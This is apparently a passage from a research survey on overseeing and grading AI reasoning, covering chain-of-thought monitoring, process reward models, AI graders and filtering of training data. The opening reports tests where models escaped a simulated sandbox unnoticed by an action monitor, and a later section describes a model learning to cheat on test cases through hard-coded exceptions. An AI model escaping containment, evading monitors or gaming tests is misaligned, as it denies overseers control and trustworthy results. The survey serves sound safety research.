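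Monitoring actions alone hasn't made up for the loss. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

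The 25 experts interviewed for the research behind UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether models that reason entirely inside their internal state will replace those that write their reasoning down.

### A chain of five conditions

Davies and Bearman treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose that AI companies publish a measurement for each.

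| Condition | What companies would disclose |
|---|---|
| The trace exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access to traces and details of the model's architecture for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | A legibility score |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from a set of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
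| The trace adds something to monitoring actions alone | The difference in performance with and without the trace |

One failure can affect several measurements, and the earliest condition that fails indicates where the problem began. For example, if a model stops needing its trace, detection may get worse even though the monitor is just as good. For the second condition, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow the trace. It separately measures coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to produce the output. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is faithful.

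The experiments on motivated reasoning show why the later conditions need to be measured separately. Those traces were readable and may have been faithful, but a small monitor still withdrew correct alarms after reading them. But the third condition seems too strict if taken literally, because an unfaithful trace can still be useful. The monitor in Yang and colleagues' study sometimes caught a model whose trace hid the real reason for its answer.

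The last measurement is ambiguous by itself. A small difference between monitoring with and without traces could mean that the traces have become uninformative, or that the actions already reveal nearly everything, as may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in METR's tests. Publishing the catch rate and false alarm rate for each kind of monitoring would distinguish these possibilities.

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None of the three had reported all five measurements, but together they had covered all five. The proposal lets companies choose their own tests so that they can adopt better ones as they appear, but this means two companies' figures for the same condition may not be comparable.

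## Methods for grading reasoning step by step

Step-by-step grading, unlike monitoring, has to determine whether the reasoning is sound. The methods differ in what the grader receives, what it produces and which mistakes it tends to miss.

### One flawed solution, graded five ways

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) includes a grading guide built around a simple problem. In a class of 24 students, half are reading silently, a third are playing board games, and the rest are catching up on homework. How many are doing homework? Here is an invented solution with two mistakes that cancel out:

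1. Half of 24 is 12, so 12 students are reading.
2. A third of 24 is 6, so 6 are playing board games.
3. 12 + 6 = 20, so 20 students are accounted for.
4. 24 − 20 = 4, so 4 are doing homework.

The answer is right, but each of these methods can find fault with the steps:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | Problem and steps | −1, 0 or +1 for each step | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
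| First-error detection | Problem and whole solution | Number of the first wrong step, or "none" | Step 2 |
| Process reward model | Problem and the steps so far | A score from 0 to 1 for each step | 0.98, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 (invented scores) |
| Rubric | Solution and a scoring guide | An overall score | 1 or 2 out of 3 |
| Formal proof checker | Statement and proof in a formal language | Accept or reject | Rejects step 2, if someone translates the solution line by line |

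The rubric score for this solution is uncertain because the guide gives 2 for sound reasoning with a minor slip in the last calculation and 1 for a significant error in reasoning, while this solution has a sensible plan and two slips, neither in the last step. At least the score doesn't depend only on whether the answer is right. In the guide's own examples, a well-reasoned solution with a wrong answer gets 2, and a disordered one with the right answer gets 1.

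Expert grading of whole proofs doesn't apply here because the solution is a calculation, not a proof.

### Human step labels and process reward models

PRM800K, the best-known collection of step labels made by people, has about 800,000 labels for individual steps in AI solutions to competition mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step as incorrect (−1), neutral (0) or correct (+1).

Steps that follow a mistake are often hard to label. Annotators could reasonably disagree about Step 4 above, which subtracts correctly from a total that is right only by luck. *TOOLCOMP* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in 485 tasks that require tools such as web search. Whenever a step was wrong, annotators rewrote it before the model continued, so each later step started from sound work. The drawback is that the finished reasoning is partly human and not what a model would have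 produced alone.

Developers train process reward models to imitate human labels. Such a model reads the problem and the steps up to step *t*, and gives a probability *p*ₜ that the step is correct. With *y*ₜ = 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the standard training objective is to minimise

loss = −Σₜ [*y*ₜ ln *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)]

With the scores in the table, the four steps contribute 0.02, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.51. If the model had scored the false second step 0.9 instead of 0.1, that step alone would have contributed 2.30, so training penalizes confident mistakes most.

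The training objective teaches the model to reproduce its labels, whatever they measure. Zhang and colleagues found that when labels are based on whether a model can still reach the right answer, the trained model drifts towards scoring the answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to read what follows each step and look for corrections. If a later passage corrects a mistake that began in the current step, that step is labelled incorrect even if the solution reaches the right answer.

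Some methods don't need step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes one, ImplicitPRM, that learns only from whether whole solutions are right. It scores text by how much more probability the trained model assigns it than a reference model does. Human labels still seem valuable for finding errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated labels did very badly at locating errors, and the best model overall was trained with large-scale step supervision.

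### Finding the first error

First-error detection avoids the question of how to label later steps. ProcessBench, the usual test, mixes flawed and flawless solutions. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which a grader names the right step, and *b* is the share of flawless solutions that it passes, then

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A grader that passes everything scores zero. *GPRM* (2026) contrasts this test with PRMBench, which also asks for every later error.

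Scores fall as problems get harder. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 82 out of 100 on school-level problems, 77 on competition problems and about 66 on two olympiad-level sets. On one olympiad set, it found the first error in about 55% of flawed solutions and passed about 86% of flawless ones. Further training made it catch more errors but also reject more flawless solutions, and its F1 score hardly changed.

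Ordinary language models can also find errors in reasoning to some extent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave two small models only flawed solutions, so they just had to locate the error. They did so in about half of the school-level solutions and a third of the olympiad-level ones. Guessing from position alone would have been right about 20% of the time at best. Reasoning about images is also difficult to grade. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), the best model compared scored 62 on a related measure of how well models classify each step.

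The mistakes of leading models may be the hardest to find. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the correct answer, eight AI graders identified the exact first error in 26% of the flawed solutions on average. With it, they did so in only 38%.

Graders often accepted flawed solutions when they were given a false answer. In 177 cases, a grader had located the first error exactly without being given an answer. After the researchers told the graders that the solution's wrong conclusion was known to be correct, the graders passed 55% of those solutions.

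People also find it hard to agree on where an error begins. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the step where it began. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the second figure to 64%. An AI grader that picks a step next to the one a person marked may therefore have identified the same mistake and placed it defensibly.

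### Rubrics for particular tasks

Rubrics are useful where grading reasoning as "correct" or "incorrect" is too coarse. Doctors often have to reason from incomplete evidence, so *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) sets clinical defensibility, not logical certainty, as the standard for each inference. On its five-point scale for validity, reasoning gets a 3 if it has one or two questionable inferences that don't materially change the main conclusion.

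A rubric can also follow the stages of a task. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) grades medical calculations separately for the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's record, the arithmetic and the final answer. An AI judge agreed with experts on 98% of final answers but only 78% of the extracted values. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* instead has a judge compare a model's reasoning with steps that experts wrote in advance. This gives the judge specific steps to check for, but the judge could undervalue a sound argument that uses different ones.

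Open-ended tasks need more elaborate scoring. Huang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *MM-OPERA*, asked models to connect unrelated things, such as an armadillo and the fabric Kevlar, which both offer protection. An AI judge splits the explanation into steps and scores each one:

*s*ₜ = α*R*ₜ*D*ₜ + (1 − α)*K*ₜ

*R* is how reasonable the step is and *D* is how specific it is, both from 0 to 1. *K* is 1 if the step adds relevant knowledge and 0 otherwise, and α sets the balance. The total is Σ *s*ₜδᵗ, where δ makes later steps count for less.

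This discount can reward longer reasoning, although Huang and colleagues say it favours efficient reasoning. No step can score below zero, so adding a step at the end never lowers the total. With δ = 0.9, two perfect steps earn 1.71 points and three earn 2.44.

Scores from fully automatic formulas match human ratings only weakly. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, combined measures of coherence, repetition and support from evidence into one formula. Its agreement with human ratings was between 0.17 and 0.34 on four sets of traces, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. The AI judge they compared it with scored no higher than 0.08.

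### Expert grading of whole proofs

Experts usually grade a mathematical proof as a whole, because a proof can lack a crucial step even if every line in it is true. They read the statement and the proof, then give a score or a pass/fail grade. This takes so much expert time that researchers increasingly use AI judges.

AI judges can be reliable for strong proofs but too generous to weak ones. In *GTBench* (2026), three experts and GPT-4o graded proofs in graph theory. They passed almost the same share of GPT-5's proofs (81% and 82%), but GPT-4o passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's, while the experts passed 12%.

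Researchers disagree about whether cheap models can judge proofs well enough. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) says its researchers gave up on using proof problems because the best judges cost too much and the smaller ones were inaccurate or favoured certain models. Three months later, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reported that the best cheap open models matched leading ones on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote made a pass more trustworthy, but a majority vote accepted more of the good proofs. The best judge changed from one benchmark to another, so the earlier team's caution still makes sense.

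AI judges have a more serious weakness when grading problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes one such problem in algebra. Human graders gave zero to solutions that "proved" the statement with invented algebraic facts, but nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. On another faulty problem, DeepSeek-V3 took marks off a solution that had correctly found a counterexample, because the question seemed to expect a proof.

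### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof written in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the language's rules and earlier results, so confident prose can't get a faulty step accepted.

The formal verifier also does not fill gaps in the reasoning. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concluded "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. The verifier rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

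If the checker accepts a formal proof, the proof is valid, but someone first has to translate the original argument into that form. In the classroom problem, a translator could write "if 24/2 + 24/3 + *h* = 24, then *h* = 4" and prove it correctly. The checker would accept the proof, even though the written solution says that a third of 24 is 6. Only a line-by-line translation would expose that mistake. A translator can also repair a gap without noticing, or formalize a slightly different statement from the one in the question.

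Even when the translation is faithful, the checker doesn't assess much of what makes an explanation good, such as whether a reader could follow the argument or whether it shows why the result is true. A clear and convincing explanation will also fail the check until someone writes out the routine details that human readers don't need.

### Correcting a step grader's errors

Most reasoning has no formal version, so researchers often rely on inexpensive AI graders. In *LUCID* (November 2026), Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak examined how one of these graders goes wrong. They had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound, then compared its grades with the human labels, counting a step as sound only if annotators had marked it +1.

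GPT-5-mini was too strict, and much more so for some steps than for others:

| Steps | Share called sound by GPT-5-mini, minus share called sound by people |
|---|---|
| All | −7.8 points |
| Calculations | −14.6 |
| Checks of earlier work | −11.9 |
| First fifth of the trace | +2.7 |
| Last fifth of the trace | −32.2 |
| Longer than 200 characters | about −30 |

These uneven errors could lead to false findings. People judged 92% of the steps towards the end of a trace to be sound, about the same as elsewhere, but a researcher who relied on GPT-5-mini would conclude that reasoning gets much worse there.

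In one of LUCID's two corrections, researchers measure the grader's errors on about 1,000 human-labelled steps, describe those errors to the grader in plain words and have it regrade new steps. This cut the overall gap from 7.8 points to 0.9 and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. However, 91.6% of the steps were sound, so a grader that approved every step would have been more accurate.

In the reported figures, 84 of every 1,000 steps were unsound. GPT-5-mini found about 18 of them before the feedback and 17 after it, while its false alarms fell from about 144 to 76. The feedback made it less likely to flag steps, but no better at spotting errors. Murugaboopathy and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a test with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. Telling the grader only how far off it was overall worked as well as describing its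 errors by type and position.

The other correction is statistical, and improves estimates about a whole collection of steps. A separate model predicts the human verdict on every step from GPT-5-mini's grade and from the step's type, length and position, along with the problem's difficulty. Each step then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = μ + (*b*/π)(*Y* − μ)

Here μ is the prediction, *Y* is the human label, π is the chance that a step was chosen for labelling, and *b* is 1 if it was chosen and 0 if not. If people label one step in ten at random, each difference between label and prediction counts ten times, to represent the labelled step and nine that nobody checked. If the predictions average 83% sound and people judge the labelled steps sound 8 percentage points more often than predicted, the corrected average is 91%.

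This method works even when the predictions are poor, as long as the labelled steps are a random sample. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used it to estimate how a step's features relate to its soundness. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 0.84, compared with 6.09 for an estimate from those labels alone. With about 1,200 labels, the two estimates were equally accurate.

The accuracy of other AI judges also depends on the type of step. *C2-Faith* found that words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were unusually common in the altered steps that a judge had wrongly accepted. The judge did better with steps that contained concrete mathematical expressions, which it could check.

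### Agreement between graders

LUCID corrects a grader towards human labels, so it is only as good as those labels. Researchers often assess labels by checking whether two people agree, but a high rate of agreement can be nearly meaningless. Cohen's kappa compares it with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

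In October 2026, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, had 12 graduate students inspect AI reasoning about audio clips, with two people independently judging each pair of traces. They agreed 94% of the time on whether reasoning was valid, yet kappa was −0.03. A simple example gives the same result. Two annotators judge 100 traces, and each calls three invalid, but not the same three:

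| | B says valid | B says invalid |
|---|---|---|
| A says valid | 94 | 3 |
| A says invalid | 3 | 0 |

They agree on 94 traces. Chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.9418, so

κ = (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = −0.03

Kappa would have been 1 if both annotators had rejected the same three traces, so it depends on only a handful of cases. Kim and colleagues relied on raw agreement for this question because the labels were so lopsided, but two people who each rejected three traces at random would agree about as often. The inspection therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the annotators could recognise invalid reasoning.

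A better test includes plenty of flawed reasoning. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted medical solutions so that about a third of the steps were wrong, and physicians then labelled the steps. The physicians agreed less often, 84.7% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69 because chance agreement was only about 51%.

Kim and colleagues also had annotators choose which had better reasoning, a short original trace or a longer version that continued it. The annotators agreed on 50% of pairs, with a kappa of −0.09. Lopsided labels can't explain the low kappa here, since the annotators preferred the longer version only 65% of the time. Chance agreement at that rate is 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, so they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

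The 65% may still reflect a real average preference, but the same result would appear if annotators generally liked longer or revised traces and paid little attention to the particular pair. The screen always showed the original on the left and marked the correct answer, so annotators knew which trace was the revision and what answer it should reach.

Holistic ratings like these can describe a group's tastes, but one or two ratings can't establish which trace reasons better. Narrower questions are more promising, though their answers also need to vary enough to be useful. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a rating of "coherence" after their pilot because annotators gave the same value 92% of the time.

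### Comparing only right answers

A grader may prefer a trace just because its answer is right. An October 2026 diagnostic in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) rules this out by comparing only responses with correct answers. In the regression from the start of this report, the outcome is then 1 for every trace, so the outcome term adds the same amount to every rating and can't explain why one trace scores higher than another.

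Gwak and Ritter studied two automatic ways of choosing among a model's correct solutions. One favours solutions the model wrote with high confidence. The other favours solutions in which the model's uncertainty varies overall but changes smoothly from one part to the next. An AI judge, given neither the selection method nor a reference answer, then scored the chosen solutions for validity, sufficiency, consistency and relevance.

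Correct solutions chosen for confidence won more often than they lost against correct solutions picked at random, by 13.2 percentage points for one small model and 11.7 for another. Those chosen for the uncertainty pattern lost more often than they won, by 7.7 and 0.5 points. More than half of the comparisons were ties. Because all the solutions were correct, their final answers can't explain these differences, but the judge's preferences could.

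*Solver to System* (2026) applies the same idea to faulty scientific code, scoring a model's reasons only when the model correctly called the code invalid. The judge wasn't blind to the verdict, since 89% of the explanations stated it, but this matters less because every scored explanation came with a correct verdict.

The physics study shows how much a result can change when only solutions with right answers are counted. When Yeadon and colleagues gave AI graders the correct answers, the graders' average accuracy at telling flawed solutions from flawless ones rose from 64% to 80%, where 50% is chance. Among solutions with right answers, it rose only from 59% to 60%, so nearly all the apparent improvement came from checking the final answer.

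Researchers can also hold the answer fixed and damage the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, did this to audit a metric from Wen and colleagues that counts a solution only if its answer is right and an AI judge approves its reasoning. They edited 720 correct solutions and recorded how many each judge accepted:

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | The metric's original judge |
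|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, answer still right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer still right | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed to a wrong one | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong value used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no measurable difference to the judges. Two of them reacted strongly to a wrong final answer, but less so when the reasoning had been altered to match it. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps depended on the altered numbers, so some of the changes may have been harmless. That wouldn't explain why two judges were more willing to accept a wrong value when it was carried through the solution.

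### How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning

The earlier finding that only about half of right answers to olympiad problems had sound reasoning describes models from 2025 and should not be applied to current ones. More recent figures depend heavily on the grader. In Taşaltı and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.6 approved the reasoning behind 62% of right answers from an older generation of small models and 95% from a newer one. The same judge accepted 98% of solutions with a changed number, so its approval rates are weak evidence of how many solutions are sound, though the newer models may well reason better.

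Expert checking gives clearer results for physics, where much of the work is mathematical. Of the 154 right answers in Yeadon and colleagues' collection, 24 (16%) contained an error in the reasoning. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the result.

Only two of the 154 solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. One of them addressed whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a player fits a mute. The model correctly said that it falls, but argued from a drop in amplitude instead of from the mute's added mass. The rate of flawed solutions is therefore 16% or 1.3%, depending on what counts as flawed. The researchers knew the correct answers when they settled the labels, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors.

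Rates in medicine vary even more. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on Spain's exam for medical specialists. In 13% to 38% of their right answers, the models dismissed at least one wrong option for a wrong reason, and the smallest model did worst. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the AI judge sometimes misread reasons about negatively worded options. A model that makes this kind of mistake may still have chosen the right option for a good reason.

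*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) separates the critical steps, those that matter most, from the rest. When the model MedGemma-27B answered correctly, 24% of its steps were factually wrong, but only 5% of the critical ones were. When it answered incorrectly, 32% of the critical steps were wrong.

In a study of rheumatoid arthritis that the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites, a model's diagnoses were 95% accurate, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces. Even if every wrong diagnosis had a flawed trace, at least about 66% of the correct ones must have had one too.

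Two other medical studies report results for right and wrong answers together. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found reasoning errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, with rates from 1.7% to 26.7% depending on the model. In *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), clinicians judged about 92% of one model's reasons for its diagnoses valid, but only 67% of its reasons for choosing a specific billing code supported that code.

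A model's confidence is little help in spotting right answers that rest on flawed reasoning. On the Spanish exam, the models were about as confident when they had dismissed an option for a wrong reason as when all their reasons were sound.

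## What happens when training data are filtered by answer or by reasoning

Developers often train a model on solutions that it or another model wrote, and they rarely keep every solution. Filtering the solutions also tests whether a grader can recognise good reasoning. If it can, models trained on the solutions it keeps should do better than models trained on an equal number of other solutions.

### Two kinds of filter

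Outcome filtering keeps a solution if its final answer is right. Process filtering keeps it if a grader judges the reasoning sound. Many developers use both. In *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro solve each training question in several styles, such as step by step or as pseudocode. They threw out the solutions with wrong answers, then had an AI judge remove any remaining ones with invented or spurious steps.

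The 100 decisions from the start of this report show what each filter does. Suppose the grader classifies reasoning correctly 80% of the time, whatever the outcome:

| Filter | Examples kept | Share with good reasoning | Share with right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 60% |
| Outcome | 60 | 67% | 100% |
| Process | 50 | 80% | 72% |
| Both | 36 | 89% | 100% |

Using both filters gives the best reasoning but leaves only 36 examples, and having less data can make the trained model worse.

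When Lei and colleagues skipped both of their filters, average accuracy on three tests fell from 70% to 66% for one small model and from 70% to 56% for another, even though both models had more training data. This doesn't show which filter mattered. To test process filtering alone, a study has to start from solutions that all have right answers.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on code that contained no cheating, and afterwards it cheated more. They gave the model simple programming problems with a few test cases, one of which expected a wrong result. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by adding an exception for that one input, which the researchers counted as cheating.

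Researchers told a model to pass the tests even if that meant adding exceptions, and it cheated in 28% of its responses. They sampled ten responses to each problem and kept only honest ones, which left 146 examples. Then they deleted the instruction from these examples and trained the model on them. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than it had before training.

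When the researchers left the instruction in the examples, training made the model cheat less, so the code and traces alone can't explain the increase. The researchers think deleting the instruction taught the model to consider cheating without being asked, which made it cheat more.

Most of the traces looked harmless. An AI judge found that 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noticed that one was wrong. The researchers shared ten random examples at a reader's request and classed two as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent. In one of the suspicious traces, the model planned to return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy a faulty test, but wrote code that correctly returned the largest. A process filter that removed only openly suspicious traces would have kept most of the data. One researcher predicted that halving the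 mentions of tests would weaken the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in other models, but had not yet tested this.

Some readers doubted that the filter had caught all the cheating. The researchers had checked many examples by hand and removed two or three cheats that the AI judge had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that didn't need a judge. However, the filter looked only for this kind of cheating, not for errors. One of the ten random programs was supposed to count the swaps needed to move every 0 in a list ahead of every 1. The reasoning was right, but the code counted the zeros on the wrong side, so it returned 0 instead of 1 for the list "1, 0".

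The examples might also have carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up, since the same model had written them. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. But every model cheated more when the instruction had been deleted than when it had been left in. A hidden signal therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have contributed to the especially strong effect in GPT-4o-mini.

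The researchers reported that training on their honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all cheated. One reader objected that the ordinary training had kept the instruction to cheat, so that model may have learned to cheat mainly when told to. A more serious problem is that the experiment can't prove that the reasoning caused the cheating, because the researchers didn't train a model on the code without the reasoning traces. They agreed that this test would be valuable. They also don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

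### Choosing among successful runs

In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether process filtering helps when every outcome is already right. They collected about 20,400 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 worked on tasks as agents. An AI grader scored each step for its relevance to the goal, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. A run passed the filter if its outcome was right and its average process score was at least 0.65 out of 1. About 7,200 runs passed, and the researchers kept the 5,000 with the highest scores. For comparison, they picked 5,000 at random from all the runs with right outcomes.

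They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on each set. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Passes, untrained | Passes, random runs | Passes, filtered runs | Outcome score, untrained | Outcome score, random runs | Outcome score, filtered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 26 | 34 | 44 | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| 30B | 44 | 57 | 73 | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
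| 80B | 52 | 67 | 86 | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

The passes are probably counts out of 229 tasks, not percentages, because the best of the leading models passed only 76.4% of the same tasks. To pass, a model also needed a process score of at least 0.60 from the same grader that had chosen the training data, which gave the models trained on filtered runs an advantage.

The outcome score is a fairer measure because it leaves out the process score. Training on random runs raised the outcome score by 0.04 to 0.05, while training on filtered runs raised it by about 0.13, roughly three times as much, so the filter selected more useful training data. At least a third of all runs with right outcomes passed the filter, so the random set must have included many good runs too.

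It's less clear that sounder reasoning made the difference, because the process score also rewards directness. In one successful six-step run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the volume of a fish bag in a university paper. It opened one irrelevant web page, which lowered its score from about 0.78 to 0.66. A second irrelevant page would have lowered the score to 0.58, too low to pass the filter. The filter may therefore have favoured easier tasks, shorter runs or the most efficient of the three models, and Wu and colleagues didn't match the two sets on any of these.

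### Can wrong answers still teach?

Filtering out solutions with wrong answers also lowers the share of hard problems in the training data. Suppose a model attempts 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The filter keeps 450 easy solutions and 50 hard ones, so hard problems fall from half of the data to a tenth. A model trained on the filtered data has few examples of how to approach hard problems.

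Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hint Tuning* that this loss matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write shorter traces, using its own attempts at 1,000 difficult problems. They cut each trace down to the part that a simpler model needed to reach the right answer, and kept the whole trace if the simpler model still failed. They compared training on all 1,000 traces with training on the 421 that had right answers.

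The model trained on all the data scored 50.0% on one mathematics competition and 53.3% on another, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% for the model trained only on right answers. Fan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning process can matter more than whether the answer is correct, because failed attempts still show how to break a problem down and check intermediate results.

These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gaps are probably only two and six problems. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts at each problem, the model trained on all 1,000 traces scored 32.7% on the second competition instead of 53.3%, about the same as the 33.3% for the model trained only on traces with right answers. The original model scored 73.3% on the first competition, so both kinds of training made it much worse.

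Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, ran a larger test. They had a Qwen3 model attempt 2,500 competition problems, and it solved 768 without help. They trained a smaller model on all 2,500 traces, on the 768 successful ones, or on sets that also included repaired traces:

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition | Average proof score (0–7) | Proofs scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 |
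|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided traces | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Successful unaided traces | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Successful and repaired traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same, without 121 faulty traces | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

The first two rows are a direct test of outcome filtering. Throwing out the 1,732 failed traces made little difference, even though it removed more than two-thirds of the data. The failed traces may have taught the model nothing, or they may have done some harm that the benefit of extra data cancelled out. Training on a random 768 of the 2,500 traces would help separate these explanations.

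To repair a failed trace, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution. Gemini cut the trace back to the last useful step and added a hint in the original model's style, and the original model continued from there. Gemini repeated this, with stronger hints if necessary, until it accepted the solution or time ran out. Training with the repaired traces included and the faulty ones removed gave AIME accuracy 3.9 points higher than training on all the unaided traces (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.9).

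This suggests that outcome filtering loses something valuable by dropping hard problems. But the hints also added knowledge from a stronger model, so the problems themselves may not account for all of the benefit. Nor does this show that training on wrong reasoning helps, because Gemini had cut the failed reasoning out.

The last row of the table is also an example of process filtering. Gemini had accepted the final solution for all 2,130 traces, so a filter that checked only the solutions would have kept every trace. But 121 of them had faults, mostly damage from automatic shortening. Removing these, less than 6% of the data, raised AIME accuracy by about 3 points and the number of high-scoring proofs from 25 to 41, though the average proof score fell slightly.

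The trained models also imitated the hints. Even with no tutor present, the model in the last row wrote passages like them in 30.5% of its proof attempts, while models trained without hints never did. Like the model that learned to cheat from honest code, it had learned a habit from the traces, and the answers alone wouldn't reveal that habit.

### Removing wrong answers in software repair

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Co-PatcheR*, found that filtering out wrong answers helped when they trained small models to repair software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the training traces. For locating faults, they trained one model on about 2,000 filtered traces and another on the same number of unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered traces was substantially more accurate. Filtering also helped with writing repairs and with writing tests for them.

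Tang and colleagues suggest that a model has already seen a lot of mathematics before this training, so mathematical traces mainly teach it how to set out its reasoning, and a few wrong answers do little harm. They think software repair is less familiar, so the model has to learn the content from the traces as well. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Another difference is that Fan and colleagues' model learned from its own traces, whose mistakes it was already prone to make, whereas Tang and colleagues' models learned from a different model's traces and could pick up new mistakes.

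Right answers weren't always enough in software repair either. Tang and colleagues also gave the model that wrote the traces the correct repair and had it write reasoning that led there, without mentioning that it had seen the repair. When the model lacked information, it invented details, such as functions that weren't in the code it was given. The researchers examined ten problems that their repair model had solved before training on these traces but failed afterward, and six of the failures involved invented names. An outcome filter can't remove the traces with invented details, because every trace ends in the correct repair.

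### Sample size, difficulty and length

A filter can change how many examples remain, how hard their problems are and how long the traces are. Any of these could affect the trained model even if the filter doesn't separate good reasoning from bad.

| Comparison | Number of examples | Difficulty | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: filtered or random successful runs | Equal | Not matched | Not matched |
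| Fan and colleagues: all traces or only right answers | 1,000 or 421 | Filter removed harder problems | Filter removed many long traces |
| Mahdavi and colleagues: all unaided traces or only successful ones | 2,500 or 768 | Filter removed harder problems | Not matched |
| Tang and colleagues: filtered or unfiltered traces for locating faults | Equal | Not matched | Filter also removed very long traces |

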